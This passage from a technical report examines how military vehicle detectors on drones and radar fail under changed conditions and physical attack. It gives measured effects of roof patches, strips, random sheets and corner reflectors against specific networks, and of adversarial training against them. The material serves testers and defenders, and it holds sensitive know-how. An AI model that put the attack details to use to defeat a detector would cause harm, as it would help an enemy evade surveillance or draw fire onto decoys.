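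This suggests a remedy, which is to show the network only a square around the vehicle. ARMOR's training on blacked-out backgrounds follows similar reasoning. In Shaya's test, cropping raised accuracy on new scenes by 8 points, to 30.8%, and cost about 2 points on familiar ones. By the same break-even sum as for ARMOR, cropping pays off once about 21% of the images come from new scenes. So the benefit transfers, and yet the network still gets more than two-thirds of the vehicles wrong. (Shaya also knew where each vehicle was. A system in the field has to find it first.)

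A change in the radar's viewing angle causes a second large loss of accuracy. Shaya varied the depression angle, which is how steeply the radar looks down, while keeping the amount of training data fixed. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45. A network trained at a single angle scored between 83% and 89% when tested at that angle.

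Gaps in the data can do more harm when they affect only some vehicle types. In one experiment, a network trained on images of 40 vehicle types at 15 degrees was 22.4% accurate on the same types at 60 degrees. When Shaya added training images at 60 degrees for 30 of the types, accuracy on the other ten fell to 9.0%. The network classified 89.5% of their images as one of the 30 types, apparently because it had learned to associate the 60-degree view with those types. Accuracy on the 30 types was 68.6%, so an operator who tested only those would have seen little sign of the problem.

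An armed force could easily create this situation by collecting radar images of its own vehicles from every angle and the enemy's from one or two. Because the radar's angle is known, Shaya proposes a simple safeguard in which the system calculates how far that angle is from the nearest training image of each candidate vehicle and passes the new image to an analyst when the gap is large.

### Which remedies transfer?

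Data augmentation is the easiest remedy to apply. Engineers add altered copies of the training images, perhaps flipped, blurred or noisy, so that the model learns to give the same answer despite the alteration. This can work well against the alterations they anticipated, but it may not help with others. In 2020, Taori and colleagues found that robustness to artificial alterations was at most a weak predictor of robustness to changes that arise naturally in photographs. Only training on more diverse data improved results on several of these natural changes. Maven's recovery in Ukraine fits this finding, although it was not an experiment.

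Shaya's results complicate the advice to diversify training data. A radar network that trained only on images taken at 30 degrees scored 71.0% at 45 degrees. When Shaya replaced half of the training images with images taken at 15 degrees, the score fell to 63.9%, because the network had fewer examples from 30 degrees, the angle that mattered most. Much more data at every angle might reverse this, but Shaya didn't test it. A defence project with a fixed budget for collecting images may gain more from images close to the expected mission conditions than from more varied ones.

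Simulated training images could ease the shortage. Engineers build a computer model of an enemy vehicle and calculate how it would look to a given sensor from any angle. IRIS-SAR, a radar dataset that Liu and colleagues list, covers 355 simulated types, far more than anyone has measured. But simulated radar images differ from measured ones in their backgrounds, the vehicle's echoes and speckle, the grainy pattern typical of radar. IRIS-SAR also leaves out objects that would hide part of the vehicle in complicated surroundings.

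Shaya's experiment with missing angles also suggests that a network trained on measured images of friendly vehicles and simulated images of enemy ones could learn that a simulated look means "enemy". It would then do well on simulated tests but might label real enemy vehicles as friendly. Simulating the friendly vehicles too would remove that clue.

Domain generalisation methods train a model on data from several known conditions to prepare it for unknown ones. Some penalise the model for relying on features whose meaning changes between conditions. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested such methods on image benchmarks in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) and found that carefully tuned ordinary training did about as well.

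A method can also improve accuracy under one change in conditions and reduce it under another. HDANet, a radar network from Liu and colleagues' own laboratory, learns to outline vehicles as well as identify them. On new scenes its accuracy was 33.6%, against 18.0% for ResNet34, a standard network for photographs. But HDANet did worse than ResNet34 with new depression angles (32.9% against 37.2%) and with a new polarisation, the orientation of the radio waves (63.1% against 70.5%). The two networks differ in more than the outlining task, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of outlining. Still, choosing HDANet for its results on new scenes would have meant lower accuracy under the other two changes.

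Larger pretraining has the best results of the four remedies, with some exceptions. Pretraining teaches a network general features from a large collection of images before it is trained on the task itself. SARATR-X is a HiViT network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images. Liu and colleagues tested it alongside HiViT with ordinary pretraining and ConvNeXt, a strong network from general computer vision. The table gives their accuracy in per cent.

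| Change between training and test | HiViT | SARATR-X | Gain over HiViT | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.8 | 96.4 | +9.6 | 96.0 |
| New radar frequency band | 70.7 | 89.2 | +18.5 | 88.4 |
| New polarisation | 67.1 | 84.6 | +17.5 | 83.1 |
| New depression angle | 31.4 | 39.9 | +8.5 | 43.1 |
| New compass direction of view | 22.8 | 26.4 | +3.6 | 21.1 |
| New scene | 15.8 | 19.5 | +3.7 | 16.5 |

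SARATR-X, which is pretrained on radar images, outperforms HiViT under every change in conditions, most of all when the band or polarisation is new. Most of that advantage disappears when it is compared with ConvNeXt, and it does worse than ConvNeXt at new depression angles. Liu and colleagues froze some of the lower layers in networks of HiViT's type, which may have held back the version with ordinary pretraining. A project that already uses ConvNeXt would gain little from switching to SARATR-X.

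Radar pretraining also did not reduce the reliance on backgrounds. With the vehicle erased, SARATR-X scored 4 to 6 points higher than ConvNeXt in Shaya's tests, although the two scored almost the same on full images. SARATR-X learned by filling in hidden parts of radar images. Shaya suggests, but has not tested, that this may have taught it a great deal about terrain, which would help it in familiar places but mislead it in new ones.

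Li and colleagues found a similar pattern when models had to name the scene in damaged overhead photographs, the one task where this held. Models pretrained by filling in hidden parts of images lost 12 to 29 points, while those pretrained to match images with written descriptions lost 5 to 8. Li and colleagues think that descriptions teach a model about the content of an image, which blur and noise affect less than they affect fine detail.

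The ranking reversed when the models labelled pixels. GeoRSCLIP, which learned from descriptions of images, had the smallest average drop in score, from 51.4 to 46.3. ScaleMAE, which learned by filling in missing parts of images, dropped further but still scored 60.0 on damaged pictures because it started much higher. A guideline that ranked models by smallest drop would therefore rank GeoRSCLIP higher, even though it does worse in bad weather. Network size had no consistent effect either. A larger GeoRSCLIP dropped less than the smaller one when naming scenes, but more when labelling pixels.

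### Simulating a particular sensor

Nobody can photograph every target in every condition, so some tests will have to use artificially degraded images. Ordinary augmentation software can blur a picture, but its settings don't correspond to any actual lens. The Natural Robustness Toolkit, or NRTK (2026), is free software that simulates specific camera equipment instead. The software company Kitware, which released version 1.0 in April 2026, develops it for a Pentagon programme that supplies shared tools for testing AI (Kitware, *CDAO JATIC*).

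The tester starts with a sharp picture and describes the camera to imitate, including its focal length, aperture diameter (the width of the opening that admits light) and pixel spacing. NRTK passes these to pyBSM, a library that models how light travels through the air and how the sensor turns it into an image. The tester can then run the detector on the resulting image, changing one setting at a time to find where performance becomes unacceptable. NRTK's developers also intend it for comparing cameras that nobody has built yet.

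Basic optics shows what this adds. Light spreads as it passes through an aperture, and the angle of the resulting blur is roughly

$$\theta \approx 1.22\,\frac{\lambda}{D},$$

where $\lambda$ is the wavelength of the light and $D$ is the aperture's diameter. For green light and a 10-millimetre aperture, the blur is about 13 centimetres wide at a range of 2 kilometres. With the 50-millimetre lens from the earlier example, each pixel covers 20 centimetres at that range, so the blur stays within one pixel. Narrowing the aperture to 5 millimetres widens it to 27 centimetres, and neighbouring pixels begin to mix. A test that uses "blur level 3" can't tell a designer whether the smaller aperture is acceptable.

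The method has limits that more accurate physics won't remove. Simulating a lens can't reveal the far side of a tank or add detail that the original picture lacks. If the original pictures all show desert, the simulated ones will too. New objects and a green background contributed heavily to Maven's failure in the Philippines. Kitware describes the toolkit's effects as validated, but a project team needs evidence for its own sensor and detector.

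The most direct evidence comes from matched pictures. A team can photograph the same vehicles on a clear day and in haze, add simulated haze to the clear pictures, and run the detector on both hazy sets. If it finds 60% of the vehicles in real haze but 80% in simulated haze, the simulation is too mild, and a system that passed the simulated test could fail in use. Even if both figures were 60%, the team should check whether the detector missed the same vehicles, because the totals could match by coincidence if it missed dark vehicles in one set and distant ones in the other. Radar researchers can already make this check with the SAMPLE dataset, described by Liu and colleagues, which pairs simulated images with measured ones for ten types of vehicle.

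A technique's advantage over the plain detector also needs to be checked against real conditions. Suppose that extra training on blurred pictures raises the score from 60% to 75% in simulated haze, but only from 60% to 61% in real haze. The simulation would match the plain detector's real score exactly, yet show a gain of 15 points where the real gain is 1. This kind of error is most likely when engineers use the same software to produce the training and test images, because the detector can learn patterns specific to that software.

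The settings for each effect should come from equipment in service, including old and dirty examples, because a manufacturer's data sheet describes a new camera. The team also has to apply the effects in the order they occur. Haze and lens blur come before video compression, which may then discard the faint detail that is left. A detector could cope with haze or compression alone but fail when a hazy picture arrives over a poor link.

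## What can an enemy do to a model's inputs outside the laboratory?

An enemy can look for the change that a drone's detector handles worst, apply it only to the vehicles that matter, and try another change if that one fails. Haze, by contrast, degrades the picture in the same way whichever detector the drone carries. Robustness benchmarks do include an attacker, but they restrict the attacker in ways that no army would accept.

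### The benchmark attacker and the military one

The benchmark attacker starts with a digital image $x$ that the model $f$ correctly labels $y$, and adds a change $\delta$ to its pixels. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *SRAW-Attack*, give the usual form of the problem:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathcal{L}(f(x+\delta),\,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ measures how wrong the model's answer is, and the condition on the right limits each pixel's change to at most $\epsilon$. With a limit of 8 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, a pixel at 100 can end up anywhere from 92 to 108, which a person will hardly notice. The attacker knows the whole model and so can compute its gradient, which shows how to alter each pixel to increase the error fastest.

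*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) calls this the "standard" threat model in machine-learning research, but says it is unclear how it applies to vision models in practice. One difficulty is that the attacker has to change the pixels after the camera records them and before the model processes them, and someone who could do that on a drone's computer could simply blank the picture. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, regard digital attacks mainly as a source of examples for training more robust models.

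An enemy army alters a model's inputs before the sensor records them, by changing the vehicle, the ground around it, or the light and radio waves that reach the sensor.

| | Benchmark attacker | Military attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A wrong answer on a given image | Keep vehicles from being hit, draw fire onto decoys, or make operators distrust the system |
| Knowledge | The complete model | Anything from guesswork to a working copy taken from captured equipment |
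| Access | Pixels of the digital image | Objects, surroundings, signals and sometimes the data link |
| Constraint | A maximum change to each pixel | Money, labour, time, the need to keep moving, and what human observers would notice |

Some of the military options require no knowledge of the model at all. Smoke hides a column from a camera, and jamming can drown a radar's echoes in noise or cut the link to the analyst. Decoys cause false alarms instead, so a test that counts only missed vehicles will not register them. (An enemy can also plant text for a language model to read, which is a separate problem.)

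An enemy may learn more about a model during a war. Du and colleagues consider full knowledge plausible when the detector comes from open-source software or when the attacker obtains it and reverse-engineers it. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), which reviews documented attacks on civilian AI systems, finds that attackers typically begin by looking for a way to query the model without limit. The enemy cannot do this with a detector on a drone in flight, because they cannot see its output. If the drone crashes in enemy territory, however, engineers there may be able to run the detector on as many images as they like.

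### Printed patches seen from above

Woo and Lee released the most relevant patch study for drones in June 2026. They tested three designs against YOLOv3, which they had retrained on overhead pictures of cars. The first was an A0 sheet (1,189 by 841 millimetres) on the roof. The second was three strips around the car, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide, and the third used only the two side strips. The field pictures came from a tenth-floor position about 40 metres above a side street and from a drone 60 metres above a car park.

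In simulation, where software pastes the patch into a picture, the three strips reduced the detector's confidence the most, but in the field the roof sheet reduced it more than the strips did. The field columns below show the detector's average confidence for a car with the patch divided by its average without, so a lower number means a stronger attack. These figures are for cars parked in sunshine on the side street.

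| Patch | Confidence lost in simulation | Mean average precision in simulation | Grey car, field | White car, field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 56.2% | 1 | 1 |
| Random pattern on the roof | 29.1% | 20.0% | not tested | not tested |
| Optimised sheet on the roof | 72.6% | 6.0% | 0.251 | 0.285 |
| Three optimised strips | 85.5% | 7.5% | 0.429 | 0.748 |
| Two optimised strips | 67.4% | 10.9% | not tested | not tested |

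In Du and colleagues' sample pictures, unmarked cars scored about 0.9. The strips would lower the white car's score from there to about 0.67, so a detector with the usual threshold of 0.50 would still report the car. The roof sheet would lower the score to about 0.26, below the threshold. A defence team that relied on the simulation would therefore have prepared for the wrong placement.

Woo and Lee suggest that strips on the ground work by disturbing the car's surroundings, which requires exact placement. Placement is always exact on screen, but in a street the viewpoint shifts and the car may stop a little to one side, whereas a sheet on the roof moves with the car. This explanation is plausible, but neither study tested it directly, and the ranking of the two placements may not hold elsewhere. *Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world* (Lian, Wang and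 colleagues, 2023) reports strong physical results from patterns placed only around the target.

The reversal also depends on the measure used. By mean average precision, the roof sheet was already slightly ahead in simulation, at 6.0% compared with 7.5%, so a tester using that score would have picked the right placement. But in the side-street test of ARMOR, average precision was misleading and confidence was informative, so neither measure is safe to use alone.

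These papers provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. Woo and Lee credit their field results to Du and colleagues, and the figures are the same, so the field trial is five years older than the 2026 study and involved three cars. Wang and colleagues tested ARMOR with 780 training pictures of a side street, exactly as many as Du and colleagues collected, and with a drone over a car park, so they probably used the same two places as Du and colleagues. These tests give a defence ministry very little evidence about tanks in a forest.

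Transfer is a problem for attackers too, as the attack worked unevenly even between these two places. On the street, the roof sheet cut the model's confidence in detecting the white car by 71% in sunshine. In the car park, with a sheet made for that site, the cut was 25%, while confidence for a blue car in the shade fell by 79%. The height, camera and background all changed together, so the results don't show which mattered most.

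The random pattern deserves more attention than either paper gives it. A sheet of random colours on the roof, which anyone could print without knowing anything about the detector, lowered mean average precision from 56.2% to 20.0%. The optimised sheet lowered it to 6.0%. The random sheet therefore achieved nearly three-quarters of the optimised sheet's reduction in precision, but only two-fifths of its reduction in confidence.

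### Radar reflectors, so far only in simulation

A synthetic aperture radar records echoes, so printed colours have little effect on its images. An enemy can change those echoes with corner reflectors, which are metal plates joined at right angles. They bounce radar waves back towards their source and appear in the image as bright spots. People find radar images hard to interpret, so the attacker has less need to make the changes subtle.

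Earlier studies of such attacks assumed that the attacker knew the radar's viewing direction. That may be reasonable for a satellite on a predictable orbit, but less so for an aircraft. *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) removed this assumption. The researchers simulated reflectors 30 centimetres across on and around the ten military vehicles in the MSTAR dataset, and looked for one arrangement per vehicle that would work from every direction. Their main target was AConvNet, a network designed for radar images, which correctly identifies 99.6% of unaltered test images. The fooling rate is the share of correctly identified images that the network misidentifies once the reflectors are added.

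| Attacker's knowledge of the viewing angle | Reflectors | Placement | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | Random | 7.4% |
| None | 3 | Calculated | 40.7% |
| None | 4 | Calculated | 69.1% |
| None | 8 | Calculated | 82.2% |
| Within 45 degrees | 1 | Calculated | 47.3% |
| Exact | 1 | Calculated | up to 99.2% |

A fooling rate of 69.1% would leave AConvNet with a robust accuracy of about 31%. The 99.2% figure is much weaker evidence than it looks, because Lemeire and colleagues scored each arrangement only on the image they had calculated it for. They decline to compare their rates with those of earlier attacks, which mostly rest on the same idealised case.

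Calculated placement fooled the network more than nine times as often as random placement, a far larger gap than for the printed sheets. An enemy who scattered reflectors around a tank at random would therefore achieve little against this network. But the enemy may not need full knowledge of the network. Arrangements calculated for AConvNet fooled AlexNet, a general-purpose image network, 76.9% of the time. Arrangements transferred much less well between several other pairs of networks, and MobileNetV2 was consistently the hardest to fool.

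These attacks were carried out only in software, although researchers call them "physical". Lemeire and colleagues state that "no validated end-to-end physical flight implementations exist in the literature", and this applies to their own attack as well as every earlier one. Their simulation adds the reflectors' echoes to an existing image of the vehicle. It leaves out echoes that bounce between the reflectors and the hull, and cases where the vehicle hides a reflector from the radar. The attacker must know the radar's specifications and place and aim each reflector precisely. Some of the calculated positions might block a hatch or a sensor, and if the vehicle moves relative to its background, the crew may have to realign all the reflectors.

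The choice of dataset adds further doubt, because networks trained on MSTAR can get much of the information they need from the ground around the target, as Shaya showed by erasing the vehicles from the images. Zhang and colleagues call the result "negative robustness", meaning that a network seems to resist changes to a vehicle because it relies on the background. A network trained to ignore the background might be easier or harder to fool with reflectors, and nobody has run the flight test that would show which.

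Attacks on the radar image itself are even further from use in the field. Zhang and colleagues fooled eight networks 78.6% of the time on average by slightly warping digital MSTAR images, mostly in the background. They concede that producing this distortion physically "remains challenging", but suggest it might be possible with deceptive jamming, in which a transmitter sends the radar false echoes.

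### Tyres, paint and decoys

Some examples come from war rather than planned experiments, although their effects are harder to establish. In 2023, satellite pictures showed Russian Tu-95 and Tu-160 bombers at Engels-2 Air Base with car tyres laid over their wings and fuselages. Tyres later appeared on other types of aircraft.

Some observers thought the tyres were makeshift armour against small drones. Others, including the defence news site The War Zone, thought they were meant to confuse missiles that compare sensor images with stored pictures of the target. According to The Aviationist's *Some Of The Russian Tu-95s Covered With Car Tires Miss Engines* (2023), some of the covered bombers had no engines or propellers, and the base was well beyond the believed range of Ukraine's Neptune missile, one of the suspected threats. The site also noted that the tyres seemed to have changed how the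 bombers looked in radar images.

A year later, Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, brought up the tactic at CSIS's public discussion *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024) on 13 September. She said that with tyres on the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) presents this as official confirmation of the Russian motive, but the words it quotes describe only an effect on computer vision models, with no mention of Russia, a missile or a test result.

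Russia's use of tyres on its aircraft is confirmed, and a senior American official has said that the method works against many models. Russia's intention is still an inference, though a good one. No public report shows that tyres made a missile miss, and The War Zone's *Russia really is using tires to protect its bombers from attack* says that their effect is unknown and would depend on the attacking system. SlashGear's *Why Do Some Russian Fighter Jets Have Tires On Wings?* notes that the tyres did not protect aircraft during Operation Spider's Web, Ukraine's 2025 drone raid on Russian air bases, because of how Ukraine carried it out. A missile that matches stored pictures may also work quite differently from a neural network, so success against one would not prove success against the other.

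Russia has also painted silhouettes of aircraft on the tarmac at its bases, and one of a submarine at a naval base. In 2023 it gave some warships of its Black Sea fleet new paint schemes, apparently for similar reasons. Ukraine has so far used physical decoys more widely than Russia. General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, warned in August 2024 that an inflatable fighter would no longer fool an advanced algorithm, and that a good decoy has to imitate a real aircraft's signature and daily routine.

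A defence against patches, such as PAD, may be of little use here. PAD blacks out regions that look out of place, but blacking out every tyre on a bomber would also remove much of the aircraft's outline. It would not help with a silhouette on the tarmac, which a detector should ignore but might report.

Moore's main point was about speed. If it takes six months to retrain a model to recognise aircraft with tyres, she said, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day and break it again. Suppose that the enemy changes its coverings every $T_e$ days and retraining takes $T_r$ days. If retraining starts at once and works perfectly, the detector can handle the current covering for a share of the time equal to

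$$\max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{T_r}{T_e}\right).$$

The share is 80% if retraining takes two days and the covering changes every ten days, but zero if retraining takes six months and the covering changes every month. Maven's retraining took only a night, but it depended on good pictures and working links.

### Would a state bother to compute gradients?

The use of tyres and paint supports one side of a long-running dispute over whether research reflects what attackers actually do. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that it has drifted away from real attacks. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that stemmed from adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning detector looks for phishing pages, websites that imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector was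 uncertain about some 9,000 samples. The great majority were unlike anything in its training data, and among the rest the researchers found decades-old tricks.

The economic argument is that attackers choose the method that works for the least money and effort. In a 2021 contest to get past a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the first- and third-placed teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Research rarely considers either money or effort. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on machine learning attacks and defences from the leading security conferences of 2019 to 2021, and found three that gave a cost in money and none that counted human effort.

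*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about another civilian system, software that detects intruders in computer networks. It argues that real attackers can't obtain a deployed model's gradients, and that the most practical attacks are simple changes made blindly.

This evidence has a gap because the 9,000 samples were only those about which the detector was unsure. A well-optimised attack should make a detector confident in the wrong answer, so such a page would not have been included. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge the general difficulty, ending their poster by saying that real attackers may compute gradients, but "we cannot prove it (yet)". They also regard the existing research as significant, so calling gradient attacks a mere distraction goes further than they do.

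The opposing case rests on the difference between a criminal and a state. An army can capture equipment, employ specialists for years and spread the cost over many vehicles. Suppose that a calculated pattern costs $F$ to develop and, compared with ordinary camouflage, saves an extra share $\Delta q$ of vehicles worth $v$ each, at an extra cost of $\Delta c$ per vehicle. It pays for itself once the number of vehicles $N$ satisfies

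$$N > \frac{F}{v\,\Delta q-\Delta c}.$$

Suppose the pattern costs $5 million to develop and almost nothing to print, and saves an extra 5% of vehicles worth $2 million each. It would then break even at 50 vehicles. These figures are invented, but large armies have thousands of vehicles, so the work could be justified by even a small advantage over netting, though not without one.

Frequent updates to the detector would make attacks harder, but perhaps not by much. In the side-street test, the patch made against an earlier version of the model still seriously impaired the detector. A captured drone that is a few months out of date may therefore be enough for an enemy to make an effective patch.

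States are interested in attacking military AI. The US Air Force's office for basic research funded SAIPAS, and the Pentagon's SABER programme is setting up a red team to attack such systems. Lemeire and colleagues write that these attacks appeal to states because they are stealthy and less likely than weapons to escalate a conflict. But no public case is known of a state using a gradient-based attack in combat. The lack of public cases is weaker evidence that none have happened than it would be for phishing, because neither the attacker nor the victim has much reason to publish.

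The measurements suggest that what an enemy can do depends on the sensor. Against the overhead camera, a random sheet did a large part of the damage, so simple measures are the more urgent concern. Against the radar network, random reflectors did almost nothing and calculated ones did a great deal, at least in simulation. A tester should therefore try simple measures first on every system, because they are the most likely, and then use gradients or a similar search to look for worse failures. The search is worthwhile even if no enemy ever does one, because it shows how badly a given kind of change could affect the detector. It covers only that kind of change, so finding the worst possible printed sheet doesn't show what a tarpaulin over the whole truck would do.

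### What a military threat model must specify

A threat model makes the security analysis that JSP 936 requires specific enough to test. Apruzzese and colleagues recommend describing the attacker's goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy in relation to the whole system, and including costs. The term "white-box attacker" is too vague, since some researchers use it for an attacker who has the training data and others for one who does not.

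A usable version for the drone's vehicle detector might read as follows. The enemy wants drones flying at 60 to 120 metres to miss its supply trucks, or to waste munitions on decoys. It starts with no copy of the detector but knows the design is based on YOLO, and it obtains a working copy within three months. Each crew has one hour and $200 of materials per truck, and the truck must still be able to drive. The enemy can set out two decoys for every real truck and change its coverings every two weeks. An analyst checks every detection, but not pictures with no detections.

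Each of these statements changes the test. Because of the three-month limit, testers need results both for an attacker who lacks the model and for one who has it. The budget covers netting, paint and a printed sheet, but not some elaborate coverings. Testers also need to count false alarms because of the decoys, since a detector that reported every truck and every decoy would be right only one time in three. The last statement makes missed trucks more serious than false alarms, because the analyst can correct only the false alarms.

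The threat model should also include the viewing conditions, because they affected which attack was strongest in both the patch and the reflector studies. A team should state the range of heights, angles, lighting and backgrounds, and whether the enemy can predict them. It should also name the ordinary measures, such as netting or a random pattern, that testers will compare with an optimised attack. Otherwise, testers could credit a technique for stopping a sophisticated patch without noticing that a tarpaulin still defeats it.

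A threat model also needs a date and a list of events that should trigger a review. One such event is the loss of a drone over enemy territory, because the assumption that the enemy has no copy of the detector may then be false. Another is the appearance of a new kind of covering in reconnaissance pictures, even if the detector still works against it.

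## Does adversarial training still protect when the sensor or the attack changes?

Adversarial training is the most widely studied way to harden a model against deliberate attack. Engineers attack the model as it learns and train it on the altered inputs. On photographs, this works well against the kind of attack used in training. It gives partial protection against some other kinds and makes the model more vulnerable to a few. Radar results look good so far, but they lack the comparisons needed to show a real benefit.

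### How the training works

The training alternates between two steps. In the inner step, software takes an image $x$ with the correct label $y$ and searches for the permitted change $\delta$ that makes the model's answer most wrong. In the outer step, it adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ so that the model does better on the altered image. The whole procedure is usually written as

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)\Big],$$

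where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training images and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the error.

The inner search usually uses projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD computes the gradient, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that increases the error, trims any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats this perhaps ten times.

The limit $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. A common value is 8/255, which lets each pixel value in a photograph change by up to 8 of the 255 steps between black and white. With a budget of zero, the procedure is ordinary training. A larger budget prepares the model for stronger changes, but only of the kind the formula permits, which is small changes to any or all of the pixels.

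Adversarial training could help against one attack and hurt against another, as an invented example shows. Suppose a detector adds up evidence from 1,020 pixels and reports a truck when the total exceeds 5. A truck brightens 1,000 of these pixels by 0.02 each and the other 20 by 0.5 each, for a total of 30. An attacker who darkens every pixel by 0.03 lowers the total by 30.6, so the detector misses the truck. Adversarial training would teach the detector to ignore the 1,000 weakly brightened pixels.

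| Pixels the detector uses | No interference | Every pixel darkened by 0.03 | Netting over the 20 strong pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,020 | 30 | −0.6 | 20 |
| Only the 20 strong ones | 10 | 9.4 | 0 |

The trained detector resists the faint darkening almost completely. But it has lost two-thirds of its evidence on clean pictures, and it now fails on a piece of netting that the original detector would have handled. Real networks are far more complicated than this, but *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) cites a 2019 theoretical analysis in which Tsipras and colleagues also concluded that some loss of ordinary accuracy is inherent in robustness, not just a result of poor training.

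### The best results on photographs

RobustBench is the main public leaderboard for this kind of robustness. Its standard test is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, but the leaderboard also accepts results from stronger attacks that researchers design for a particular model. The table gives the highest robust accuracies listed in Ecosyste.ms' *RobustBench*, a copy of the project's documentation. CIFAR-10 contains tiny photographs in ten categories, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in a thousand categories.

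| Test set | Budget | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16, adversarially trained (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10, ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | Swin-L, adversarially trained (2023) | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.52% | 0.00% |

Bunzel found in July 2026 that the newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024. Even so, the record-holding models resist attack on well over half of all images, compared with none for an undefended model.

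Measured robustness depends on the attack used. Bunzel reports that MeanSparse, a different CIFAR-10 leader, has a robust accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack. Ecosyste.ms lists it at 73.10%, probably because someone has since found a better attack on it. On ImageNet, the corresponding figures are 62.12% and 58.92%.

Testing with a weak attack can make a model look more robust than it is. In a demonstration on 50 CIFAR-10 images, one hardened model had a robust accuracy of 58% under a simple PGD attack. Two of AutoAttack's four attacks lowered it to 52%. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that when AutoAttack's developers re-examined more than 50 published defences in 2020, robust accuracy was lower than first reported in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points.

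RobustBench also excludes defences that AutoAttack can't test reliably: those that involve randomness, run an optimisation each time they process an image, or leave an attacker no gradient to follow. A supplier of such a defence can't cite a leaderboard result for it, and a tester who relies on AutoAttack alone may overestimate its robustness.

### When the attack changes

Kang, Sun and colleagues at OpenAI, Stanford and elsewhere tested whether adversarial training against one kind of attack protects against others (*Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, 2019). They used five kinds of attack on a 100-category subset of ImageNet, in 32 combinations of kind and strength. One kind, elastic distortion, bends the picture slightly without changing its colours.

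Training models against strong elastic distortion made them better at resisting it but worse at resisting every other kind of attack. The researchers could see this only because they varied the strength. At a single strength, a defence can appear to transfer because the new attack is too weak to have much effect, or appear to fail because the new attack is unusually strong.

Their next study put numbers on the more common case. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, trained models against small changes to every pixel and then attacked them in six other ways. These included elastic distortion, changes to the data inside a compressed JPEG file, and artificial fog and snow that an optimiser had arranged to do the most harm. For each attack $A$, they scored a model $M$ at six strengths:

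$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\epsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\epsilon_k)}.$$

The numerator is the sum of the model's accuracies under the attack, and the denominator is the sum of the best accuracies achieved by models trained specifically against that attack. A score of 100 means that the model does as well as if its engineers had known the attack in advance and trained against it.

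| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Score against the attack type used in training | Average score against six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1/255 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Kang and colleagues conclude that existing defences give little robustness to unforeseen attacks. That seems slightly harsh, since training at 4/255 tripled the average score and lowered clean accuracy by less than 3 points. But the score was still less than half of what targeted training could achieve, and training beyond 8/255 was counterproductive. If a guideline required suppliers to submit the model with the highest score against the standard attack, they would choose the one trained at 16/255. That model does worse than the 4/255 model against all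 other attacks, and its clean accuracy is another 9 points lower.

Limiting the total size of the change (its $L_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of all the squared changes) instead of the change to each pixel gave a better average of 50.7, with a clean accuracy of 76.8%. This helped against most of the unforeseen attacks, but not much against fog. Training against both kinds of change at once took twice as much computation and raised the average only to 50.9.

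Adversarially trained models can also do worse in ordinary fog. In an example on Ecosyste.ms, models classified 1,000 CIFAR-10 images under heavy simulated fog, which nobody had optimised to cause errors. The model with ordinary training got 74.4% right, while three adversarially trained models got 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. According to the same documentation, adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of image damage, so a good average can hide a serious weakness in one kind of weather. These particular models would have been a poor choice for a camera drone in a foggy region unless the enemy attacked very often.

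AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of ordinary image alterations, did well against weather and helped a little against attacks. In the second study by Kang and colleagues, it raised a ResNet-50's average score from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly raised its clean accuracy. Adversarial training scores far higher, but AugMix takes less computation because it doesn't search for attacks during training.

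### Patches and combinations of attacks

Printed patches fall outside the usual budgets. A patch changes only part of the picture, but it can turn a white roof black. Suppose it covers 50 by 50 pixels of a 224-by-224 colour image and changes each of its 7,500 colour values by 100 on the 0–255 scale. The largest change to any value is then more than 12 times a budget of 8/255. The patch's $L_2$ norm is $100\sqrt{7500}$, or about 8,700, while the largest $L_2$ budget Kang and colleagues trained against was 4,800. Adversarial training within these budgets may still help against such a patch, but its training objective does not cover changes this large.

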